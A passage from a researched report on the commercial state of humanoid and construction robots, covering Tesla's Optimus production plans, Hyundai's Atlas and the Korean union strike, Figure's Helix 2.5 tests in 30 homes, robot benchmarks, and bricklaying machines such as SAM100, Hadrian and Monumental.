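| A useful robot, made at scale, around the fourth quarter of 2027 | October 2026 | Not yet due |

Musk repeated the last target at Tesla's shareholder meeting on 3 December 2026, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026), and 凤凰网's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026) gave the same date. He did not say how many robots Tesla would build, as Hale (2026) noted in *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027*, so "at scale" could mean a few thousand a year or a million. In early 2025 Musk expected large-scale use in less than a year, and at the end of 2026 he still expected large-scale production to be about a year away.

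### The production line in Fremont

Tesla stopped making its Model S and Model X cars in Fremont, California, to make room for Optimus. It designed the new line to build 1 million robots a year, according to its *Q1 2026 Update* (2026), and is preparing a second in Texas for 10 million. At full capacity, the Fremont line would take about two weeks to match the 38,000 humanoids that Counterpoint counted worldwide in the first nine months of 2026.

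Optimus's actual output is unknown. The factory capacity table in Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) has a dash instead of a figure for Optimus. 易 (2026) reported in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* that Tesla said in October it had built its first production-quality robots, but did not disclose figures for production, orders or sales. Musk also told investors not to expect large sales in 2027.

Tesla has installed most of the Fremont line. Musk said it would take at least a year to reach about 20,000 robots a week because parts of the design were still changing. Optimus has about 10,000 unique parts, many of them with no existing supplier, and the part that is hardest to get limits the output of the whole line. If each part independently had a 99.99 per cent chance of arriving on time and passing inspection in a given week, Tesla would have everything it needs in only about 37 per cent of weeks.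 Tesla took about a year to get Model 3 production up to 5,000 cars a week, a quarter of the weekly rate Musk wants for Optimus.

### Hands, wear and training data

On Tesla's October earnings call, Musk said that the robot's hands, durability and AI all still needed work. An engineer called the hand one of the hardest pieces of hardware and said that Tesla still had doubts about the reliability of its custom gears. Musk said the fingers have to be soft enough to handle delicate objects but also survive constant use, and they can't heal as skin does.

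Musk wants to be sure that a robot does not wear out after a month. How long it lasts greatly affects its hourly cost. 凤凰网 reported that Optimus was getting close to the expected cost of Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seat car without a steering wheel, which Tesla offers for $29,990. A $30,000 robot that wore out after a month of continuous work would cost about $41 per hour worked in purchase price alone. If it lasted five years at 20 hours a day, that would fall to about 82 cents. Tesla has not published a test of how long Optimus lasts, so any forecast of its hourly cost is largely a guess.

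Tesla's cars collect driving data from their owners' journeys, but no comparable fleet of robots exists. Tesla therefore plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots and train them in what it calls the Optimus Academy. They will first learn from data from people, then repeat tasks in simulation and in the real world. If 10,000 robots each practised for two hours a day, they would produce 20,000 hours of data daily, compared with the 90 or so planned at the Chinese training centre in Cixi. The data would help much less if the robots all practised the same few tasks. At $30,000 each, the 10,000 robots alone would cost about $300 million.

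Tesla said in July that it would use the first robots from Fremont for this training, so they will add little to its factory workforce. Tesla gave no cycle time or success rate for a robot doing factory work in either of its first two quarterly updates of 2026.

Musk argued that many impressive humanoid videos show scripted routines that would fail in ordinary conditions. He promised that by late December Tesla would release a video of Optimus doing unscripted tasks. His criticism doesn't fit every rival, since Xiaomi's robots can correct themselves when a cover jams. Lambert judged that the Chinese carmaker XPeng and Hyundai's Boston Dynamics were at least as far along as Tesla.

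### Hyundai's plan for Atlas

Hyundai bought most of Boston Dynamics, the American company that makes the legged humanoid Atlas, in 2021. In 2026 it arranged to buy nearly all of the rest (Pearl, *A South Korean Labor Union Is in Revolt Over Robots*, 2026), and by July it owned the whole company (Carscoops, *Hyundai Now Fully Owns The Robot Maker*, 2026).

Earlier versions of Atlas were hydraulic research machines, but the new one is fully electric, and Boston Dynamics intends it for regular factory work. In January 2026 Hyundai announced that Atlas would start work at its car plant in Georgia in 2028, according to 汽车商业评论's *第一场“人类大战人形机器人”，发生在汽车工厂* (2026), a Chinese trade report. It will begin by putting parts in order for human assembly workers, the same kind of job Figure 03 is trying at BMW. Hyundai plans to try Atlas on assembling parts from about 2030.

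It makes sense for Atlas to sort parts before it works on an assembly line, because speed matters less in sorting. Hyundai's dates are also more cautious than Tesla's. Its first factory deadline is more than a year away, so there are no results to compare it with yet.

No Atlas has a regular production job so far. Boston Dynamics planned to send its 2026 robots to Hyundai's robot application centre and to the AI laboratory Google DeepMind. Interesting Engineering reports that these two customers have taken the whole year's output, but Boston Dynamics has not said how many robots that is.

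The Georgia plant is already unusually automated. It opened with about 750 robots and 1,450 employees, or about one robot for every two people, whereas 汽车商业评论 put the ratio in a traditional car plant at about one for every seven. The robots weld, carry parts and do other repetitive or dangerous work, while people still do the sanding, flexible assembly and quality checks. Atlas will therefore start in a plant that Hyundai built with robots in mind, so success there would not prove that it could work in an older one.

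### The Korean union's objections

Hyundai has no date for using Atlas in South Korea, but its union there has already made the robot part of its pay negotiations. In January 2026 the union said Hyundai must not bring robots that use new technology into its plants without an agreement between workers and management. In June, workers voted 92 per cent in favour of authorising a strike (Stan, 2026, *Hyundai robot strike*). The union wanted to use the threat of a strike to secure job protections against Atlas (Lee, 2026, *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment*).

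From 13 to 15 July each shift stopped work two hours early. The Wall Street Journal, as cited by 汽车商业评论, described this as the first stoppage in the global car industry in which humanoids were an issue. The union was also asking for higher pay and bonuses, and for a retirement age of 65 instead of 60, and robots were not the main cause of the stoppage.

The union wanted guarantees on jobs, pay and transfers before the robots arrived, not a permanent ban on them. Pearl saw this as closer to surrender than revolt, since the union seemed to accept that the robots would come.

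The union wanted fixed monthly salaries for some employees because their pay depends on the hours they work. Robots could therefore reduce their pay without anyone losing their job. For example, an employee who works 40 hours a week plus 10 hours of overtime at one and a half times the normal rate would lose 27 per cent of their pay if a robot removed the overtime.

Hyundai replied that Atlas would appear only at the American plant, in 2028, and that the dispute was about pay and working conditions (Darth Sahara, 2026, *Hyundai заявила, что внедрение гуманоидных роботов не связано с бастующими рабочими*). This answers the fear of immediate replacement, but the union also worried that expansion and automation in the United States would take production, investment and hiring away from Korea. Hyundai plans to raise the Georgia plant's capacity to 500,000 vehicles a year by 2028. The effect on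 Korean workers might then be fewer new jobs, similar to the finding in the study of German manufacturing that robots mainly reduced openings for young people.

The strikes continued into August and included the union's first full-day walkout in ten years. They totalled 60 hours, disrupted production for about 120 hours across two shifts and reduced output by around 55,200 vehicles, according to The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026). Industry sources put the lost sales at more than 2.3 trillion won, or about $1.7 billion. Hyundai estimated more than 1 trillion won, according to Lee's *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production* (2026).

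On 25 August, Hyundai and its union reached a tentative deal, on which members were due to vote six days later. It would raise monthly base pay by 100,000 won (about $72), and the retirement age to 65 if the law changes. Hyundai said that both sides considered robots essential to its survival and had agreed to "transparently share information on new projects", according to Prokerala's *Hyundai Motor, labour union tentatively reach wage agreement* (2026). This is much weaker than the union's January demand, because a right to information does not let the union stop Hyundai from bringing in robots.

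### Carmakers that chose simpler machines

General Motors is testing robots without legs. Its product chief, Sterling Anderson, has said that hands are useful in a factory but that "it's not clear that legs are", according to Carscoops. GM also encourages automation by grading its suppliers on how many workers they replace with robots. Renault has introduced a headless robot, Calvin-40, for heavy lifting. Neither carmaker's results are public, so their choices reflect a judgement about cost rather than a proven advantage.

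Mercedes-Benz is testing a more complete humanoid, Apptronik's Apollo, for sorting and handling components. Apptronik has not published how many robots it has made, and Interesting Engineering described its work as pilot-scale only.

MIT's Ben Armstrong objects that simpler machines are often cheaper, but this depends on how many jobs one humanoid can do. Suppose a humanoid costs $60,000 and a fixed machine for one job costs $20,000. If a job would keep the humanoid busy all day, the fixed machine is cheaper. The humanoid is cheaper only if it can replace more than three fixed machines, doing each job for part of the day. It would also have to switch jobs quickly, and UBTech's Walker S2 needed a person to change its hand.

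A company can sometimes avoid needing a robot. Many car plants already have suppliers deliver seats in the order the cars will need them. Extending this to other parts would shift to suppliers some of the sorting that Hyundai plans to give Atlas, so the saving depends on who can do the sorting more cheaply.

Car plants may also have little left to gain from robots, because they have already automated so much. Tesla estimated in 2018 that general assembly, excluding components, made up about 3 per cent of the Model 3's cost. If that share still holds, robots that halved the cost of assembly would make the car only 1.5 per cent cheaper to build. The saving could still be worthwhile across hundreds of thousands of cars a year, and robots could also fill jobs that carmakers struggle to staff.

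But it would not justify factories for 11 million robots a year. Musk expects humanoids to bring in about 80 per cent of Tesla's revenue in the long run, and that would require selling them to other companies and eventually to households. He estimates that the first outside customers will receive theirs around the end of 2027.

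## How robots perform in places they were not trained in

To sell humanoids to other companies and to households, makers will need robots that can work in buildings they have never seen. Most factory results come from robots that engineers prepared for one station and then tested there. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) found that developers had rarely shown a robot handling new objects or places without retraining. They called this the main bottleneck, though it matters less in structured settings such as factories than on building sites.

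### Figure's test in 30 homes

In September 2026 Figure rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area to test its legged Figure 03 robot with a new model, Helix 2.5, according to its chief executive, Adcock (2026). The robot had to tidy up toys, fold towels and make a bed. Figure had collected no data in these homes, and it kept the test toys, towels and bedding out of the training data for the three jobs. The robot used whatever sofas, beds and worktops each home had. Before each trial, staff scattered the toys, dropped the towels in a heap or messed up the bed, without returning anything to a fixed position.

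*Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), a Korean summary of Figure's results, sets out the rules and the counts:

| Job | What counted as success | Time allowed | Without human-behaviour data | With human-behaviour data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying toys | All 13 to 15 toys in a basket | 1 minute per toy | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Folding towels | Four towels folded and in a basket | 3 minutes per towel | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
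| Making a bed | Two pillows and both duvet corners at the top of the bed, duvet spread out | 1 minute per pillow and per side of the duvet | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All three | | | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Figure gives the lower total as 9 per cent in its text, but its own counts work out at 8.3.

Under these strict rules, the robot got no credit for folding three towels out of four, and a trial counted as a failure if a person had to step in for safety. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) scores more leniently, awarding points for each completed step. It reports 82.5 per cent for its model on long tasks with unfamiliar objects, against 47.5 per cent for a baseline, but with only ten trials per task. A success rate depends on the test as well as the model, and *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) makes this point in its title.

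Figure chose the three jobs and the homes, and all the homes were in one region. 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), a Chinese account of the test, remarks that the homes still looked like 30 well-lit show flats. The robot was also slow with cloth. In one of Figure's videos it took more than five minutes to fold four towels, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026), although it tidied a room in about a minute and a half.

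### What the human data added

Helix 2.5 began with random settings and was first trained on Index, Figure's collection of recordings of people doing everyday activities. Figure then made three versions of the model and trained each on examples of one job from other places. The robot had therefore been trained to fold towels before it entered the homes, and only the rooms and objects were new. Figure calls this "zero-shot", although the robot did not work out how to make a bed from an instruction alone.

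The comparison model had the same design, learned from the same examples of the three jobs and was tested under the same conditions, but Figure did not train it on Index. The 48-percentage-point gap therefore measures the effect of Index. It does not show that Index is better than other sources of general knowledge, because the comparison model had none. Figure's previous model, Helix 02, started from a network that had already learned from pictures and text, and a version of that network trained for the same 30 homes would have been a tougher comparison.

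爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reports another comparison by Figure, in which Helix 2.5 had the same success rate in 30 unfamiliar homes as Helix 02 had at a single site where Figure had collected data. Helix 2.5 also needed half as many examples of the jobs. This comparison matters more to a buyer, who would not have to pay for data collection at every new address.

The increase from 8 to 56 per cent looks smaller when broken down by item. If a robot's chances with each toy are independent, a 40 per cent chance of clearing 14 toys means that it succeeds with about 94 per cent of individual toys. The comparison model's 5 per cent means about 81 per cent. For towels, the rate per item rose from 54 to 89 per cent. Index therefore cut failures by about two-thirds per toy and about three-quarters per towel. These gains produced a sevenfold increase in the overall rate because the robot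 had to finish the whole job to succeed.

By the same calculation, the robot is far from dependable. To clear all 14 toys in 99 per cent of trials, it could fail with only about one toy in 1,400, whereas it now fails with about one in 16.

Two competitors raised this point within days. Tony Zhao, who runs the home-robot company Sunday Robotics, wrote that useful work needs reliability as well as generalisation. Sunday had reported that its robot folded 778 of 785 garments (99.1 per cent). 极客公园 warned against comparing the figures directly, because each Sunday trial covered one garment and each Figure trial covered four towels. At Sunday's rate, a robot would fold four garments in a row about 96 per cent of the time, so the difference in counting explains only a small part of the gap. Differences in the variety of rooms and garments could explain more.

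A robot that completes 56 per cent of whole jobs in unfamiliar homes has clearly transferred some of what it learned, although it is too unreliable to work there unsupervised. Nikolai Ensslen, who is developing humanoid systems, argued that the results proved that a robot trained by imitation cannot generalise, because a system that generalises works in a new place every time. That definition is too strict to be useful because it doesn't count partial success.

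### Results from other developers

Helix 2.5 is a robot foundation model, meaning its developer trains it on a broad range of data before adapting it to particular tasks. Early evidence favours this approach. Rivière and Denain cite a Toyota Research Institute study, with 1,800 trials on real robots and 47,000 in simulation, in which an adapted foundation model matched or beat single-task models on nearly every task.

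Physical Intelligence, an American company that makes such models, has tested robots in unfamiliar homes since 2025. Its paper *π0.5* (2025) calls generalisation the biggest challenge in robotics. The company trained the π0.5 model on data from about 104 homes. In new homes, it performed almost as well as a model trained in those homes, although it often failed at the first try. A later model folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home. The company reports success rates of 95 per cent for T-shirts and shorts and 75 per cent for harder items such as jeans.

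The company's robots have done less well with precise work. They succeeded about 52 per cent of the time in a set of difficult challenges that included unlocking a door with a key, after training on less than nine hours of examples for most tasks. The robot took about five times as long as a person to use the key, and the company did not show it opening any other lock.

In October 2026 Physical Intelligence opened a service that lets customers upload recordings of their own task and adapt its newest models to their own robots (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026). This should make each new job cheaper to set up, but the customer still has to collect the data. Even with such data, results vary widely between models. *LM-X* (2026) gave three models the same examples of seven tasks on four kinds of robot and ran 20 trials of each task. The paper's new model succeeded 73.5 per cent of the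 time, one from the chip company Nvidia 50.7 per cent and π0.5 36.4 per cent.

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 has plugged power, USB and network cables into the front of a computer. When Rivière and Denain published their review, no robot had tried the harder job of connecting those inside the case, where the space is tight and the view is poor. In an earlier DeepMind experiment, a trained robot took about four times as long as a person to lace shoes. It succeeded 70 per cent of the time on an easy version of the task after 2,000 demonstrations, but 40 per cent of the time on a messier, more varied version after 3,000.

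Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm that picks and stows goods in warehouses, shows what a robot can do when only the objects vary. It handles items as varied as books and bags of sweets at close to human speed, and calls for a person when it can't manage one. Roboticists interviewed by Rivière and Denain put the reliability of such warehouse robots above 99 per cent. But Vulcan never has to find its way around a new room, and it works in an area closed to people.

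DYNA Robotics achieved similar reliability by also limiting the kinds of objects its robot handles. The robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a success rate of 99.4 per cent, at about 60 per cent of human speed. The company's customers send it towels and napkins, not the mix of clothes in a household laundry basket.

### Independent tests on real robots

Outside researchers have begun to run the same tests on many companies' models. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and Lee, 2025) describes more than 600 comparisons in which evaluators at seven universities and institutes ran pairs of models on the same type of robot arm and recorded which did better. This ranks models without favouring any developer, but it cannot show whether the best one is good enough for a job. The tasks are also mostly picking things up and putting them down, as itcanthink's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell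 Us About The State of Robot Learning?* notes.

*VLA-REPLICA* (2026) measures the effect of change directly by repeating tasks in altered scenes. On the eight tasks tested under both conditions, one model succeeded in 8 of 40 attempts in familiar scenes and 4 of 40 in altered ones. That is too few attempts to measure the drop precisely, and the model did badly even in the familiar scenes.

Since September 2026, general language models have had the highest scores on several benchmarks, ahead of models built for robots. The language models write code to move the robot, look at the result through its cameras and then write more code. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, described how GPT-6 Astra used a cheap robot arm and some brushes to paint a recognisable picture of the Golden Gate Bridge after five tries.

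The robotics company XDOF tests models with two-armed robots on 16 tasks, including tool use, precise handling and work with soft objects, and repeats each task 30 times. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6 per cent of trials. Two months later GPT-6.2 Astra reached 41.2 per cent, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt, which earlier models had failed to do in 143 attempts. XDOF expects the test to become too easy for models soon.

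*The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that ranks robot models, combines results from many benchmarks into one index. Playground calculated that the leading model's odds of beating a 2024 reference model had doubled about every five months for two years, and then about every five weeks from September to November 2026. The best language model finished one in ten of the hardest tasks on one benchmark that uses real robots, spending about 30 minutes and $115 for each task it completed.

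Those totals include the failed attempts. With one success in ten, a single attempt takes about three minutes and costs about $11.50. Playground projects that if the recent pace lasts another year, the best model will finish about nine in ten of these tasks for roughly $12 each. At the slower two-year pace, it would finish only about a quarter. The price of running the model would also have to fall, because even $12 is expensive for three minutes' work. A worker who costs an employer $26 an hour costs $1.30 for the same time.

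Tests based on whole jobs are harder. Robots' Last Exam, which appeared in late November 2026, has ten scenes from real work, including making milk tea, making coffee and running a till. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both scored zero on the physical part, according to 新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026).

The quality of the camera image also matters. RoboColiseum, a benchmark that runs entirely in simulation, added noise to the pictures and blocked part of the lens. Every language model's score fell, and GPT-6.1 Sol lost almost four times as much as Claude Opus 5.5, according to 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*. Dust on a lens is a constant problem on a building site but a minor one in a car plant, where someone can wipe it off on a schedule.

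### Long jobs and second attempts

Making a cup of coffee takes many steps, and a mistake at any of them can spoil the result. If a robot succeeds at each step with probability *p* and the steps are independent, it finishes all *n* steps with probability *pⁿ*. At 95 per cent per step, it finishes 20 steps 36 per cent of the time and 50 steps only 8 per cent of the time. To finish 20 steps 99 per cent of the time, it would need a success rate of 99.95 per cent per step, or one failure in 2,000 steps.

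People also make mistakes at individual steps, but they usually notice and try again. Suppose a robot gets one more try whenever it notices a failure and can undo it. If *r* is the share of failures that meet both conditions, the chance of getting through a step rises from *p* to

*p* + (1 − *p*) × *r* × *p*

The table applies this to a robot that succeeds 95 per cent of the time on any one try.

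| Failures noticed and undone | Success per step | 20 steps in a row | 50 steps in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 36% | 8% |
| Half | 97.4% | 59% | 26% |
| 80 per cent | 98.8% | 79% | 55% |
| All | 99.75% | 95% | 88% |

Retrying failed steps takes little time, because a robot that succeeds at 95 per cent of steps needs only about one retry in a 20-step job. Retries also improve the result more than a modest gain in skill would. Without them, raising the success rate per step from 95 to 97 per cent would lift the chance of completing all 20 steps only to 54 per cent.

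The formula assumes that a second try is as likely to work as the first, which is often too optimistic. A cloth that slipped once because it is slippery will probably slip again. If second tries worked only half the time, a robot that noticed every failure would finish all 20 steps 60 per cent of the time instead of 95 per cent.

To do better, the robot has to change something between tries. In one of Figure's videos, Helix 2.5 failed to grasp the last toy and then reached for it from a different angle. Xiaomi's robots do something similar when a console cover jams in its rack. RoboColiseum's organisers tested what this ability depends on by taking information away from GPT-6 Astra. The model put blocks into a box in all four layouts when it had a record of its earlier actions, but in only two without it. In the other two, it picked up the block and then repeated the same failed placement.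 On another set of tasks, withholding reports of how far each movement had missed its target lowered the model's success rate from 90 to 80 per cent and raised the average time from 33 to 58 minutes.

A robot can pick up a dropped toy, but it cannot undo a badly drilled hole or a broken tile, so *r* is likely to be lower in construction than in tidying a living room. Work with irreversible steps needs either a much higher success rate on the first try or a person who checks before each of those steps.

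### The argument over data

Researchers disagree about how to close the remaining gap. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in 2025 that robots have far less training data than they need. He estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model, and robots have nothing close to that amount of experience to learn from. He doubts that video and simulation will make up the shortfall soon. He proposes using conventional engineering to make robots commercially useful, then training them on the data they collect at work. Goldberg co-founded a company that makes parcel-sorting robots on this principle, so he has a stake in this approach.

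Figure is betting on collecting large amounts of data. Index grows by about 35 minutes of recordings every second, according to 极客公园, or about 2,100 years of recordings a year. At that pace, it would take 48 years to reach 100,000 years of recordings. Figure plans to spend $1 billion over a year paying people to film their chores, according to Koetsier (2026), in *Figure's Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump In Robot Chore Success*. If all the money went on recordings at the current pace, each hour would cost about $54, and 100,000 years would cost about $48 billion.

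That sum is large, but the target may be far too high. Nobody knows whether a robot needs as many hours of experience as a person would need to read a language model's training text. One month of recording at the current pace yields about 175 years of recordings, so Figure probably reached 56 per cent with a small fraction of Goldberg's estimate.

To test whether more data keeps helping, Figure also trained models on four amounts of Index data, each twice the last, and held everything else fixed. The error in predicting the robot's next movement fell with each doubling, and the first three results predicted the fourth almost exactly. Figure calls this a scaling law, after the regular gains that language models made as they grew. Generalist, another American company, announced a similar finding in 2025. But a lower prediction error is only an indirect sign of better work, and the largest dataset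 was only eight times the size of the smallest. Figure's two success rates, with and without Index, are not enough to estimate how much another doubling would add to the 56 per cent.

Human recordings are much cheaper to collect than recordings of robots. *RDT2* gathered over 10,000 hours of demonstrations with a handheld gripper, which let people record in many homes without taking a robot along. Index collects as much in about five hours. Figure reported that a robot in its *Project Go-Big* had learned to find its way through cluttered rooms from human video alone.

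Simulation has also worked well for movement. The part of Helix 02 that keeps the robot balanced learned from over 1,000 hours of human motion and from practice in simulation, and it replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code, according to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*. Rivière and Denain explain that this does not extend easily to handling objects. Errors in the simulation matter less for movement, because a robot crossing a room can be ten centimetres off without harm and does not have to manage contact with objects.

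The language models pose a different problem for Goldberg's argument, because they were not built on a large store of robot experience. Playground found that GPT-6.2 Astra controls robots much better than its coding skill would predict. It believes that developers have started to train such models specifically for robots, but could not confirm this from public results. Whether or not they have, general knowledge from text and pictures seems to replace some of the missing robot data. It has not yet replaced the data that makes a robot fast or reliable, and the evidence for Goldberg's remedy is strongest for speed and reliability. Vulcan and DYNA's towel-folders, the most dependable machines here, do narrow jobs for paying customers and can learn from every shift.

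### The argument over touch

Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the Roomba maker iRobot, objects to the kind of data used to train robots as well as the amount. In 2025 he argued that people are dexterous because of touch, noting that a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors. A video shows where the fingers go but not how hard they press or when an object begins to slip. If he is right, a robot could not learn to fit a stiff connector just by watching people, even for 100,000 years.

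The home test does little to settle this, because toys, towels and bedding tolerate clumsy handling. It does show that human recordings can teach a robot where to go, what to pick up and where to hold it, which is useful. In RoboColiseum, a language model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly until the instructions mentioned the handles. A model trained on recordings of people cooking might not need that instruction.

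Tests that involve more contact give Brooks some support. 量子位 observed that robot models tend to do well at simple grasping and placing, but their success rates drop sharply with complex contact, tools and soft objects. Figure says the touch sensors and palm cameras in Figure 03 let Helix 02 pick out individual pills.

Other results suggest that he overstates the case. Physical Intelligence's robot turned a key without force sensing, though slowly. Playground found that the best model's odds of success on precision tasks rose 21-fold in the three months to November 2026, after a year without measurable progress. A robot can sometimes make up for missing touch by looking more carefully and trying again, but this takes longer.

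The Chinese battery maker CATL has gone furthest with this kind of work in a factory. Its humanoids plug connectors on flexible cables into battery packs, and the company claims 99 per cent reliability at human speed, according to Rivière and Denain. The result is notable because limp cables are the reason most car plants still install wiring by hand. But the packs reach the robots in a structured setting, and CATL has not shown the robots plugging the same connectors into a different product.

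## Bricklaying robots

Building sites vary even more than the furnished homes in Figure's test, so developers of construction robots have looked for tasks with as little variation as possible. Bricklaying seems to fit because the bricks are nearly identical, each goes a fixed distance from the last, and a large building needs tens of thousands of them. The lifting is also hard on the body. According to Brian Potter's essay *Where Are the Robotic Bricklayers?*, inventors patented mechanical bricklayers in 1899, 1904 and 1924, and engineers began developing robot arms for the job in the late 1980s. None of these machines sold. A few companies now lay bricks with robots on commercial sites, but people still do nearly all of the work.

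### The steps in building a wall

A mason first sets out the wall, marking where it starts, stops and turns and how high each row should be. They then spread mortar, press a brick into it and tap the brick level with a stretched string. They cut bricks to fit the ends, build the corners, leave openings for windows and doors, and fix metal ties that hold the outer layer of brick to the structure behind it. Before the mortar hardens, they shape and smooth the joints, which is called tooling or pointing. A labourer, known as a tender, keeps them supplied with bricks and fresh mortar.

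The two machines with the longest record on building sites, SAM100 and Hadrian, divide these steps differently:

| Step | SAM100 | Hadrian |
|---|---|---|
| Setting out | People, who also prepare a digital map of the bricks | People survey the site, and the robot follows a digital model |
| Spreading mortar | Robot | Robot, with adhesive in place of mortar |
| Laying | Robot, with masons levelling some bricks | Robot |
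| Cutting | People | Robot |
| Ties and reinforcement | People | People, on early projects |
| Corners and openings | People | Robot |
| Pointing | People | Not needed if render covers the wall |

### SAM100

Construction Robotics, a company in New York State, has had its SAM100 (short for "semi-automated mason") on commercial sites since 2015. The machine consists of a robot arm, a brick conveyor and a mortar dispenser on a wheeled base that moves along a scaffold. The arm picks up a brick, coats it with mortar and places it according to a digital map, while sensors correct for the platform's movement. Workers raise the scaffold as the wall grows. According to ForConstructionPros' *Robotic masons production rate more than doubles with retooling*, one mason operates the machine, a tender loads it and a second mason fixes the ties and removes excess mortar.

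The same article gives a speed of 350 bricks an hour, or about 3,000 a day, for a retooled version, up from 150 an hour for the original. The contractor Pepper Construction reported 2,600 to 2,700 bricks a day from a three-person crew at Purdue University. Estimates of a mason's output also vary. The University of Nevada, Reno's *University Arts Building construction first in Nevada to use bricklaying robot* gives an average of 250 bricks a day, while the Bulgarian news site Fakti gives about 600. At 2,650 bricks a day, SAM100 matches more than ten masons by the Nevada figure but only four or five by Fakti's.

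The robot needs long, straight walls. In Reno, masons had to lay the first five feet of any area by hand, as well as the corners and the bricks around windows and doors. Scott Peters, the company's co-founder, told the engineering society ASME in *Safety and Efficiency, Brick by Brick* that the machine was not meant for walls with many turns. It has been more useful for laying patterns, and a masonry firm at Auburn University chose it because the brick pattern was complex, according to Construction Dive.

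Peters told Building Design+Construction that the company's machines had installed more than a million square feet of wall. That total may include walls built with its other product, MULE, an arm that carries the weight of a block while a mason guides it into place. Potter noticed that the company's website featured MULE more prominently than SAM100, and thought MULE had sold much better. Fortune (2019) reported that the bricklayers' union also welcomed MULE more warmly, whereas some masons feared that SAM would take their jobs. MULE only lifts the blocks, leaving the mason to measure and adjust, so it avoids most of the problems that make SAM100 hard to use.

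### Hadrian

The Australian company FBR mounts its Hadrian robot on a truck with a 32-metre boom, so it can usually build a house from the roadside. Blocks travel along the boom to a laying head, which applies adhesive and puts them in place. The boom sways in the wind, so the head corrects its position hundreds of times a second, according to Autodesk's *This bricklaying robot is changing the future of construction*. According to FBR's *FAQs*, the adhesive cures in about 45 minutes and the machine needs a crew of two or three. FBR leaves decorative "face brick" to masons.

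Hadrian has worked much faster in tests than on whole buildings. All the figures below originally come from FBR, including the Byford building figures that The Market Online reported. The 2023 record is from FBR's *Next-generation Hadrian X® achieves lay speed record* (2023), and the 2025 test is from its *Appendix 4E & Unaudited Preliminary Financial Report* (2026).

| Work | Blocks per hour | Conditions |
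|---|---|---|
| Community centre in Byford, 2020 | 174 | Average for the building, in hail, wind and rain at times |
| House in Wellard, 2021 | 151 | 4,390 blocks in 29 laying hours |
| Speed record, 2023 | Over 300 | Testing and calibration |
| Test of the newest machine, 2025 | Over 285 | Acceptance test before use on sites |

FBR reported that three people worked on the structure at Wellard. At the pace reached there, Hadrian would lay about 1,200 blocks in an eight-hour day, or 400 per worker. Potter put an American mason's output at about 400 blocks a day, so Hadrian seems to have saved little labour at that speed. The comparison is rough, because American blocks are a different size and masons also need labourers to supply them. At 285 blocks an hour, output per person would nearly double.

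FBR also measures speed by the wall area built per hour, which is higher with larger blocks. FBR's *Appendix 4D Half year report* (2026) describes a test in which the newest machine built about 36 square metres an hour. The test lasted 81 minutes, including nine minutes of delays, so it was too short to include moving the truck between houses or waiting for another contractor to finish.

FBR took Hadrian to the United States, where the robot built ten demonstration houses in Florida, according to FilingReader (2025), an automated summary of FBR's annual meeting. The houses did not lead to a lasting American business. The option period for a joint venture with the building-materials group CRH ended in February 2025 (FBR, 2025), and FBR later shipped the robot home for upgrades.

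FBR had no revenue from building walls in the year to June 2026. Its total revenue was A$551,558, of which A$528,661 came from selling trucks it no longer needed and the rest from development work for Samsung Heavy Industries. It had A$27,814 in cash at the end of June and expected its auditor to warn of doubt about its ability to continue. In November its market value was about A$7 million, according to InvestSMART's page *FBR Ltd (ASX: FBR)*, less than the A$7.8 million price of one Hadrian.

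FBR has a non-binding agreement to sell one machine to a builder in New South Wales, and a binding contract to supply walls to AMOVEO, a maker of modular buildings. AMOVEO must buy at least 5,400 square metres over two years for A$400,000 to A$450,000, or A$74 to A$83 per square metre, including blocks and adhesive, according to Finance News Network's *FBR Secures Binding Agreement for Robotic Wall Construction*. This is very little work for such an expensive machine. Hadrian would finish it in about 19 working days at the test speed of 36 square metres an hour, or in about 55 at the Wellard speed. FBR was preparing the newest Hadrian for use in Melbourne in 2026, but it now puts much of its effort into Mantis, a welding robot for factories that uses the same stabilising technology.

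### Monumental

Monumental, founded in Amsterdam in 2021, uses small electric robots on wheels. They work in threes, as IO+ reported in *How Monumental taught robots to think like masons*. One spreads mortar and lays bricks while the other two bring supplies. Sensors on fixed posts around the site track the robots' positions. The robots therefore do the tender's job as well as some of the mason's. They finished their first façade, 15 metres long, in 2023.

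The robots are slower than bricklayers. Fakti reported that one robot lays about 350 bricks a day, against a bricklayer's 600, and that a fleet of 15 could build walls up to 12 metres high. Working at once, the 15 would lay about 5,250 bricks a day, as many as nearly nine bricklayers. The report is undated, so newer robots may be faster. Foundamental, a venture capital firm that has invested in Monumental, assumes in *Bricklaying robots* that one robot does the work of 2.9 bricklayers, and concludes that 5,200 robots would fill a British shortage of 15,000 bricklayers. At Fakti's rates, it would take almost 26,000 robots.

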